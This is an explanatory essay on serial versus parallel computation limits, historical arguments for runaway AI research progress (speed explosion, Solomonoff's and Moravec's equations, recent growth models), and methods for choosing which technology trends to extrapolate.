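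One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. This simple system can carry out any computation, so there is probably no general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the 999 before it. Predicting the paths of many colliding billiard balls is just as hard, because an engineer could in principle build a computer out of them.

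A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the size of the inherently serial problems it can solve in a single pass. It can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token allows another pass through all the layers, which can build on the results of earlier passes. How fast the model can work through a serial problem then depends on how fast it writes tokens, and running more copies of the model doesn't speed this up.

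Liu and colleagues cite several experiments in which depth did more good than width:

- On four sets of mathematics problems, Aggarwal and Welleck found that a model did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several shorter attempts using the same number of tokens.
- Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting stopped helping on PhD-level science questions, while longer reasoning kept improving the results until the model ran out of room for text.
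- In a test of controlling a simulated humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units.

These results support the advice to let models reason for longer. They are weaker evidence that the problems are inherently serial, because majority voting is a crude way to use several copies of a model. Unlike members of a research team, the copies don't divide up the work or build on each other's partial results.

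The theory also has limits, which the paper acknowledges. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, but a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may be good enough and much quicker to find. For some still harder problems, the total amount of computation is a much bigger obstacle than the need to do the steps in sequence.

One proposed shortcut, the diffusion model, may not help with problems that require a long sequence of steps. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it over many rounds, and researchers have applied the method to text as well as images. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the network has a fixed depth and the complexity of the answer doesn't grow with the problem, even an unlimited number of rounds won't let the model solve anything beyond parallel problems. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion language model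 predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The theorem assumes that the developers trained the model well and in the standard way, so it doesn't rule out other methods of refinement.

The paper calls on hardware designers to build processors that have faster clocks and move less data, although clock speeds stopped rising around 2005. Its example is Cerebras's CS-3, which uses a single chip the size of a silicon wafer. The design's main strength is its extremely fast on-chip memory, which helps language models more than a higher clock speed would.

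### Fast thinkers and slow experiments

Even an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have to wait for the results of its experiments. Some laboratories that make proteins to order deliver them in 72 hours. That wait would feel like 8,200 years to such an AI, or like three months to one that thought 30 times as fast as a person.

The waiting matters more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky suggested that astronomers who thought twice as fast would merely be twice as frustrated about getting telescope time, and particle physicists about getting accelerator time. He put pure mathematics at the other extreme, because thinking is almost the only limit there, and cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how deep its results can go.

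A hypothetical research project might take 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. If the researchers thought 20 times as fast, the project would take 43 days. If they thought a million times as fast, it would take 40. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first modest speed-up because faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting, which is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law. In experimental fields, it therefore matters little that AI systems fall far short of the predicted million-fold speed-up.

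One of Yudkowsky's replies to the objection was that most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests that thinking, not equipment, limits most research. Nobody would let a major telescope stand idle like that. This is a good argument, but it supports only a small speed-up. A laboratory open eight hours a day can triple the use of its equipment by never closing, but after that it has to buy more equipment or wait.

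He also argued that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while human brains have been the slowest part of the process, and that investors would fund faster instruments if those became the bottleneck. But he granted that building instruments takes much longer than improving an algorithm, so physical work might still hold an AI back for a time.

His last reply was that a fast mind would use its waiting time well. He proposed imagining a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a lone spirit trapped in a statue. Its members would extract everything they could from existing data, choose their experiments carefully and look for the quickest route to faster tools. He thought protein structure prediction might be such a route, because if an AI could solve it by thought alone, machinery built from individual molecules would probably follow soon.

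Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. It did so by computation, as Yudkowsky had hoped, but it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. AlphaFold has not led to the molecular machinery he had in mind. That doesn't settle whether he was right, because he was thinking of an AI that could also design the machines, and AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes.

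## Can AI research still run away if chips do not get faster?

AI research could in theory still run away without faster chips. The original argument for runaway progress needed each new generation of chips to make AI researchers think faster, so it fails if serial speed stops rising. But AI researchers can also become more numerous, or find software that needs less computing power. Either route can produce runaway growth if extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it. The evidence on which effect is larger is weak.

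### Two years, one year, six months

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, asked what would happen once AI systems were doing the research that makes computers faster. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the argument at length. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. If the workers run on the computers, each doubling also halves the calendar time they need for their next two years' worth of work:

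2 years + 1 year + 6 months + 3 months + ... = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so speed would become infinite four years after AI reached human level. Yudkowsky dated human-level AI to 2021 by extending the trend in computing speed until it reached an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, which would have put infinite speed in 2025.

The philosopher David Chalmers named this the **speed explosion** in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers 2010). He distinguished it from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design smarter machines. He argued that either could happen without the other. Chalmers started from the "familiar observation" that processing speed doubles at regular intervals, using two years as his example, but by 2010 serial programs needed more than three years to double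 in speed.

Two members of an online mailing list objected to the argument in November 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown why power should double every two *subjective* years. Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that computer power was no longer doubling every two years, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Leitl was wrong about processors but right to worry about memory. Hanson's second objection was more serious, because faster thinking doesn't necessarily shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

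### The argument as an equation

Yudkowsky put the argument in mathematical form in a December 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The post was part of a long debate with Hanson that was later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

Let t be calendar time, y the time that the researchers experience, and s the speed of computers. For human researchers, t and y are the same, so the historical trend fits two descriptions equally well: s = e^t, in which speed depends on the date, and s = e^y, in which it depends on how long researchers have worked. Yudkowsky thought the second more plausible. Researchers who run on the computers experience time at a rate of s, which gives:

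dy/dt = e^y

Moving the y terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore:

y = −ln(C − t)

s = dy/dt = 1 ÷ (C − t)

Computer speed becomes infinite when t reaches C. If speed initially doubles every 18 months, that takes 26 months.

In 2013, Yudkowsky used a simpler sum, 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months. His total is ten months longer than the equation's answer because in his sum, researchers move to new chips only after each full doubling, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

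In the post, Yudkowsky describes the scenario as completely unrealistic, and not even very interesting, because it involves faster minds but no smarter ones. In it, the researchers are "uploads" (simulations of human brains), the rest of the economy runs on the same chips, robots and scientific instruments speed up along with the researchers, and chips are still far from their physical limits.

Yudkowsky also knew by then that chips were improving by doing more in parallel. He assumed the uploads would still speed up, because engineers wouldn't yet have spread each simulation over as many processors as it could use.

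Yudkowsky gave a test for whether a feedback loop is strong. If someone handed Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, he guessed that they would produce the next doubling in 17 months instead of 18. With computers from ten years in the past, they might take 19. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A reader objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because the simulations need too much computing power. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

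### When serial speed stays fixed

Suppose AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people and new chips never make them faster. The equation becomes dy/dt = 30, so the researchers always experience 30 years per calendar year. If chip development depended only on thinking, a generation that took people 18 months would take them 18 days, and so would every later generation. Throughput would grow at a constant rate, 30 times as fast as before. The sum of the generation times no longer converges because better chips don't shorten the next generation.

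Serial speed is still rising, though more slowly. At the recent rate, performance on standard tests doubles in about eight years, so the 1996 series would total 16 years (8 + 4 + 2 + ...). For a mind limited by clock speed alone, which has risen about 2% a year, the total would be 70 years. Both totals assume that engineers can keep doubling speed indefinitely.

By 2013, Yudkowsky knew that serial speed had stalled and had stopped relying on the argument. He wrote that he no longer expected Moore's law to "play much of a role in the intelligence explosion". He thought better algorithms would probably bring larger gains than better hardware, and that an AI that needed more computing power would spread to existing machines before waiting for a factory to make new ones. He still thought the old calculation suggested that research should go substantially faster if researchers could use its results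 to speed themselves up.

### Solomonoff and Moravec didn't need faster chips

AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) calculates how many machines a sum of money buys, and the calculation would work even if no machine ever became faster. Chalmers nonetheless traces the speed explosion to Solomonoff.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million in 2025. From that point the machines would help to make computing cheaper. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, x for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for spending on machines:

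dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money buys machines that join the community, and it buys more of them as they get cheaper. In the second, doubling the community doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The constant A is set so that a community of the original size halves the price every four years.

Any positive amount of spending makes c infinite within a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 11 years at $10 million a year, which would be 2036. Spending ten times as much would shorten the time to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to 21.5 years. He expected the equations to break down before c became infinite, but thought the community could still grow a hundredfold.

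The end of clock-speed growth did not undermine this argument, because x is price-performance. The doubling time for price-performance has been about half what he assumed, or slightly more than half. The argument also requires a machine that could replace a computer scientist, and none existed by 2025.

Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) also began with exponential growth. It assumed that each new piece of knowledge W multiplies computer power V, so that V = e^W. If computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, V becomes infinite in a finite time.

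Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often replace old ones. He therefore tried a weaker assumption, in which the power of each computer grows only in proportion to knowledge and so does the number of computers. Total power is then W², and with a constant human contribution:

dW/dt = W² + 1, which gives W = tan(t)

This also becomes infinite, at t = π/2. If the number of computers grows but each one stays the same, total power is proportional to W and growth is only exponential.

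In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and also losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another contributor complained that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### Copies in place of speed

Finney's two objections can go into the equation as numbers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research that increases computing power c, and that each new chip runs more copies of them at the same speed. If twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, the growth rate of c would be proportional to c. In practice they get in each other's way, so let the growth rate be proportional to c^a, where a measures how well parallel researchers add up:

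dc/dt = g × c^(1 + a)

If a is 1, a hundred copies make progress a hundred times as fast as one, but if a is 0.4, only 6.3 times as fast. If a is 0, extra copies do not speed up progress.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved this type of equation and found that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity, however slightly it exceeds 1. Here c becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (a × g) years. A starting growth rate that would double computing power every 18 months means that g is 0.46 per year:

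| a | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 15 | never |

Having more researchers instead of faster ones therefore delays runaway growth but does not prevent it. The column for a thousandfold increase is more useful than the one for infinity, because the number of chips can never be infinite. When *a* is 0.1, feedback makes the thousandfold increase happen only about four years earlier.

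Diminishing returns can prevent runaway growth altogether. If problems get harder as computing power rises, the growth rate also falls in proportion to c^b, and the equation becomes:

dc/dt = g × c^(1 + a − b)

Computing power runs away only if a exceeds b. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.3, the difference is 0.1 and growth follows the third row of the table. If a and b are equal, computing power doubles every 18 months forever. If a stays at 0.4 and b is 0.6, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a thousandfold increase takes 32 years.

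This is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with AI already doing all the research, and it ignores the time and money needed to build factories. It also assumes that the copies never become smarter and that the computing power that runs them is also available for their experiments.

The history of chips gives some evidence about a and b. If research effort and computing power both grow at steady rates, the benefit of more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty:

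a × growth rate of research effort = b × growth rate of computing power

So a exceeds b if computing power has grown faster than the effort that went into it, and Yudkowsky says it has. Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but the power of its processors doubled in less time than the investment did. Carl Shulman illustrated the difference by noting that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people, as it would if its workforce had grown in proportion to computing power.

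This supports the case for runaway growth, but much of the record comes from the decades when Dennard scaling made progress easier. Intel also drew on discoveries made elsewhere, so its own spending was only part of the total effort.

Yudkowsky was much less impressed by science as a whole. He thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown vastly. That could mean that extra scientists add little (a low a) or that discoveries become harder (a high b). He acknowledged that he was judging most fields from a distance.

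A 1999 chess game offers a small test of how well many people can combine their abilities. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence.

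AI copies may cooperate better than people do. Yudkowsky noted that none of Kasparov's opponents could analyse a position and then copy that state of mind to a hundred others, which AI systems might be able to do. In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine's parts can exchange ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to talk. He concluded that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n, which would put a above 1.

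Diminishing returns are hard to measure because whether they appear depends on the scale. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, notes that chess programs' ratings rose linearly for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, and gives this as a reason to doubt that smarter machines would produce an intelligence explosion. But the rating scale is logarithmic. A 100-point advantage means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. The same progress was therefore exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

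### How long each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a deeper problem with the copies model. The model's equations assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, but real improvements come in rounds. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. If it has a minimum above zero, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much progress each round brings.

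In Yudkowsky's speed explosion, each round makes the researchers faster, so the next round is automatically shorter. Adding copies shortens a round only if they find a quicker way to complete it. With a = 1, the copies equation reaches infinity after 2.2 years. If new chips arrive only once a year, computing power instead grows 3.3-fold in two years, 15-fold in three and about 17,000-fold in four. It never becomes infinite, and factory limits or the laws of physics would stop this growth long before the fifth year.

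Yudkowsky made a similar point by comparing the slow building of instruments to the delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 that reactor, Enrico Fermi's uranium pile, produced 1.0006 neutrons for each one it used up. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred emerged after a delay, but the pile needed those to keep going, so its output doubled only every two minutes. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same ratio would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

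In Forethought's paper, one round of improvement takes anywhere from decades, for replacing the machines that print chips, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around it. Rewriting that software probably stops yielding improvements soon, because the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and part of that work has to be done in sequence.

The paper therefore considers a gentler course plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over from people and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and later it levels off. An observer couldn't easily tell this from a true runaway. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like a curve heading for infinity, but a quantity whose growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never reach infinity.

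### Software on the chips that already exist

Most recent models of AI-accelerated research are about software. Suppose that a company's computing power C stays fixed and its researchers make AI more efficient, so that the same chips run more AI researchers. If A is the efficiency of the software, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Forethought's paper puts this into a standard equation from growth economics:

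dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how well the work of parallel researchers adds up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ and β play the same roles as a and b, so software efficiency runs away if λ exceeds β, even if chips don't become faster, cheaper or more numerous. Forethought's paper doesn't estimate λ or β. It describes this as an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and notes that AI systems might do better by making themselves smarter as well.

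The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, does put numbers on these effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at almost every mental task. The model raises the amount of coding labour to the power of 0.5, so a hundred times as many AI programmers count as programmers who work ten times as fast. It raises computing power for experiments to the power of 0.65, and then combines the two:

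experiments completed = (w × C^−0.155 + (1 − w) × L^−0.155)^(−1 ÷ 0.155)

C and L are the adjusted amounts of computing power and coding labour, and w is the weight on computing power. The negative exponents mean that neither can fully replace the other. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Change | Experiments completed |
|---|---|
| 100 times as many programmers | 2.9 times as many |
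| 100 times as much computing power | 3.8 times as many |
| Both | 14 times as many |
| Unlimited programmers | 87 times as many |

Extra copies of AI programmers therefore add little once experiments have to wait for chips. The model also includes progress from research taste, the skill of choosing the most informative experiments. It sets the taste of a researcher better than 99.9% of the field at 3.7 times that of a typical one. An AI with better taste could learn more from the same chips, so fast progress after coding is automated depends heavily on how far taste can improve.

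These values are mostly the forecasters' judgements. One reader questioned whether computing power limits experiments, since a company like Anthropic could move chips from serving customers to research. In the example above, doubling the computing power for experiments would increase the number completed by only 25%, so a single such shift wouldn't change much. The same reader argued that researchers who run more experiments should develop better taste, which would strengthen the feedback.

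Estimates of how much AI already speeds up research vary widely. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI assistance made coding at AI companies twice as fast. He took his rough lower bound of 1.04 times from a study by METR, a group that tests AI systems, which found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of four times, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. The survey is the weakest evidence of these, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

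The forecasts have moved about as much as this evidence would suggest. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group made its 2027 forecast, for AI that can replace even the best human AI researchers, in November 2026.

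Epoch AI has built a broader model of AI development for economists and other researchers. In 2025, Epoch AI described it as a framework that still needed calibrating with real data before it could make realistic predictions, so it doesn't help settle whether λ exceeds β.

Whether AI research can run away may matter less than the mathematics implies. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software improves very fast but more slowly than an exponential, so it never runs away. AI still does 99% of AI research by the early to mid-2030s in most of the 40 simulated futures plotted there. Forethought's paper makes the same point with a simpler example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

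## How should a forecaster choose what to extrapolate?

A forecaster should extrapolate the quantity that the outcome depends on, after finding out what has made it grow and what could stop it. A smooth historical curve isn't enough to show that growth will continue. In 2003 clock speeds and transistor counts had equally smooth curves, but within about two years clock speeds had stalled while transistor counts kept growing.

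### Four curves in 2003

A forecaster in 2003 with records of clock speed, transistors per chip, operations per dollar and operations per unit of energy would have seen that all four had grown exponentially since the 1980s, three of them by 40% to 48% a year. None had ever grown for long without the others, so the forecaster couldn't have told from the records which would keep growing if the others stopped.

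Engineering could, because simple arithmetic connects the curves:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

Once a chip reaches the limit of affordable cooling, it can do more operations per second only if each one takes less energy. Energy per operation had fallen mainly because voltages had fallen, and engineers had already explained in print why that might stop. The forecaster could therefore have worked out each curve twice, once on the old trend and once with the voltage frozen, assuming a new generation of transistors every two years:

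| | Growth in ten years on the old trend | Growth in ten years with the voltage frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 29-fold | little or none |
| Transistors per chip | 33-fold | 33-fold |
| Operations per unit of energy | 180-fold | 6-fold |
| Operations per dollar | 50-fold | 6-fold to 33-fold |

Under Dennard's rules, the energy per switching event falls to 0.35 of its old value each generation, but if the voltage stays fixed, it falls only to 0.7. Doubling the number of transistors then increases the chip's power use even at the same clock speed, and a faster clock would increase it further.

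Operations per dollar would grow 6-fold a decade if a chip's price and power stayed the same and designers found no other way to save energy. They would grow 33-fold if designers saved enough energy to keep every new transistor in use. Graphics chips later improved about 16-fold a decade, which is within this range, but only after a one-off 30-fold jump when buyers switched to them from ordinary processors.

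The forecaster could tell which forecasts depended on falling voltage without knowing whether the voltage would stop falling. In the table, freezing the voltage changes the clock-speed forecast by a factor of nearly 30, the price-performance forecast by a factor of between 1.5 and 9, and the transistor forecast not at all.

Price-performance was safer to extrapolate than clock speed, partly because engineers had several ways to improve it. If clock speeds stopped rising, they could add processors. Extra processors would not speed up a program that repeatedly applies one operation to its own result, so its speed still depended on the clock.

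The right curve to extrapolate also depended on the question. Price-performance suited forecasts of brain-scale hardware. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for runaway progress relied on serial speed, so an accurate forecast of transistor counts would not have helped.

### Reference classes or mechanisms?

*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) uses serial speed to illustrate a distinction from psychology. Forecasters take an **inside view** when they predict something by working through how it happens, and an **outside view** when they ignore the details and assume it will turn out like similar things in the past. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step.

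A forecaster taking the outside view would have expected serial speed to keep growing through the next change in how engineers built computers, as it had through several before. A forecaster taking the inside view would have noticed that energy per computation wasn't falling as fast as computations per second were rising, and expected heat to become a problem around 2005. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, concluded that a well-informed inside view works better in cases like this, where engineers understand the causes well and few other technologies have similar ones. To predict how long a new textbook will take to write, he would instead look at how long similar textbooks took.

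For harder problems, Muehlhauser recommended combining several outside views, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything known about the mechanism. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is usually more than one.

Yudkowsky also had a more general objection to extending curves, which he took from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise in order to reduce unemployment further. Employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. The **Lucas critique** is that a pattern observed under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change, so a forecaster should model the causes of the pattern.

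Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, which he regarded as a record of how fast human engineers solve problems. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart continued the same curve past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the curve going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because engineers who thought much faster should push progress above the old curve. He added that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot.

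The Lucas critique also applies to slowdowns. The clock-speed curve showed what engineers achieved while voltages were falling, and it gave no information about what they could do once voltages stopped falling.

Hanson defended outside views. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, and that people should first test them on problems they know well. For the distant future, he preferred to rely on concepts that had already proved useful. His reference class for the Singularity was four past jumps in growth, brought about by animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their timing and size that another jump was perhaps overdue, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

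Yudkowsky replied that everyone who takes an outside view seems to choose a different reference class. Kurzweil compared the Singularity to Moore's law, Hanson compared it to the rise of farming, and an online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's doubling times were more precise than anyone could know. Hanson answered that he preferred categories that a substantial community of researchers had found useful, and that he didn't claim to have the one true analogy.

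A later blog post, *The outside view isn't magic*, argues that disputes over reference classes disappear once a model explains the phenomenon. That is true of chips, but Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

The end of clock-speed growth supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Engineers had tested the formula for a chip's power on decades of chips and could measure every term in it, so it met Hanson's standard as well. Nobody has a comparable formula for how research effort turns into better AI, so Hanson's warning against new theories about an unfamiliar future applies more strongly there.

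### How well simple trend laws have done

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six simple laws on the prices of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They picked a past date, fitted a law to the data before it and compared the law's forecasts with the prices that followed.

One law was a generalised Moore's law, in which the price falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. In Wright's law, the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles:

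Moore: price = B × e^(−m × time)

Wright: price = B × (total production)^(−w)

If total production grows as e^(g × time), Wright's formula produces the same exponential curve as Moore's, with m = w × g. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the study, so forecasts from the two laws were almost equally accurate. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database had too few cases of production growing in some other way to tell the laws apart.

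Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production slowed. Suppose a product's price halves every four years while its total production doubles every two. If production then takes four years to double, the price would still halve every four years under Moore's law, but every eight under Wright's law. The forecaster of 2003 had the same difficulty choosing among four curves that had always risen together.

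The laws were useful despite this. Judging by the 37,745 errors that Nagy and colleagues analysed, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Their study also gives Hanson some support, because a law that combined Moore's and Wright's fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when either law misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount. Agreement between the two laws is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

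Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on how large the errors should be. They treated progress as a random walk, in which the logarithm of the price changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

years ahead + (years ahead)² ÷ years of past data

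The expected squared error is the sum of two terms, the first from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on 5 years of past changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so misjudging the rate accounts for four-fifths of the expected squared error. With 20 years of data, each term is 20. Misjudging the rate is the larger source of error whenever the forecast covers more years than the data.

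Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Their data included several abrupt changes of trend, but these weren't large or common enough to make the method useless.

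Even so, their method would have given little warning about clock speeds. If clock speeds varied around their trend as much as the prices of similarly fast-improving technologies did, the method would have put the probability of the 70-fold shortfall of 2018 at 1% to 2%. The engineering literature of the time justified a much higher probability.

Both studies use only price data, so they cover dollars per transistor but not technical measures like clock speed. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The studies support extrapolating the price of a product, with wide margins of error, but give much weaker support for extrapolating one of its technical features.

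### Is this hindsight?

A reader of Muehlhauser's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. The reader would credit the inside view only if nearly all the experts who took it had predicted the trend's breakdown, and if they hadn't wrongly predicted it before. Clock speed meets neither condition, because chip companies were still forecasting 10 GHz and more after 2000, and engineers had announced several earlier limits that manufacturers then passed.

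Another reader, a software developer, replied that the limit had been obvious to colleagues. Light travels 15 centimetres during one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, and signals on a chip are slower and take indirect routes. The developer concluded that a chip one or two centimetres across couldn't run much above 10 GHz. The conclusion was right but the reason was wrong, because designers let signals take several cycles to cross a chip, and heat stopped clock speeds from rising first. A plausible mechanism can mislead a forecaster as easily as a badly chosen reference class, which is a reason to check it against numbers.

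A forecaster in 2003 could have used most of the reasoning behind the table of four curves. Gelsinger and the industry's roadmap had warned about heat in 2001, multi-core chips were on sale, and Bostrom had already chosen computing power per dollar over processor speed.

To find all this, a forecaster would have had to read engineers' work. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) includes a complaint that economists and sociologists had published almost nothing on what caused the pattern and had treated it as a natural trajectory.

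The forecaster could not have known when voltages would stop falling, or whether someone would find a way around the problem, as the industry had done by switching to CMOS circuits. Nobody could have predicted from a trend line that chips made for video games would become the main hardware for AI. A confident prediction in 2003 that clock speeds would stall at 4 GHz would have been right mostly by luck. The reasonable course was to take both columns of the table seriously and note which conclusions differed between them.

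### Training compute, cost and task length

By 2026 forecasters had largely replaced clock speed and MIPS with measures of AI itself, but the same questions apply.

Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. It grows when chips improve and when companies spend more, and by Epoch AI's figures, higher spending has recently contributed most of the growth. If spending on AI chips rose another 16-fold, as it did between early 2023 and late 2025, it would reach nearly $4 trillion a year in 2028, about an eighth of US economic output in 2025. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then.

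A smooth curve can hide changes in how hard it is to sustain the trend. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's law, even if the engineering was harder at some times than at others.

AI progress need not slow when growth in training compute does, because better software is a substitute for compute. Epoch AI notes that as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. A METR commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A forecaster who extrapolates only compute will miss those gains.

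The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score reflects improvements in software. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this cost had been falling about 13-fold a year. It fell much faster in one of Epoch's examples. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. The rate therefore depends heavily on which test and score the forecaster chooses.

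The cost of reaching a fixed score is a good guide to how many people will be able to afford an ability that AI already has, but a poor guide to when AI will gain a new one. The score can also stop measuring the ability if developers train their models for that particular test. Scores on every test also eventually approach a ceiling. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the scores of models listed by Understanding AI rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% through knowledge alone.

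METR measures a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, it was nearly five hours. The figure describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works. Anthropic, in a passage reposted by Ftrain, reports that 99.9% of turns in its coding tool Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes, and that METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

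The longer tasks in METR's set also tend to differ in kind from the shorter ones. The blog post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks are often simple web searches, while the long ones require specialised knowledge of programming and machine learning. A model could therefore get a longer time horizon by learning more about programming, without getting better at long projects in other fields. A 50% success rate may also be too low for real work. If a job required succeeding at four such tasks, an unsupervised model would finish it only about 6% of the time, assuming its failures were independent.

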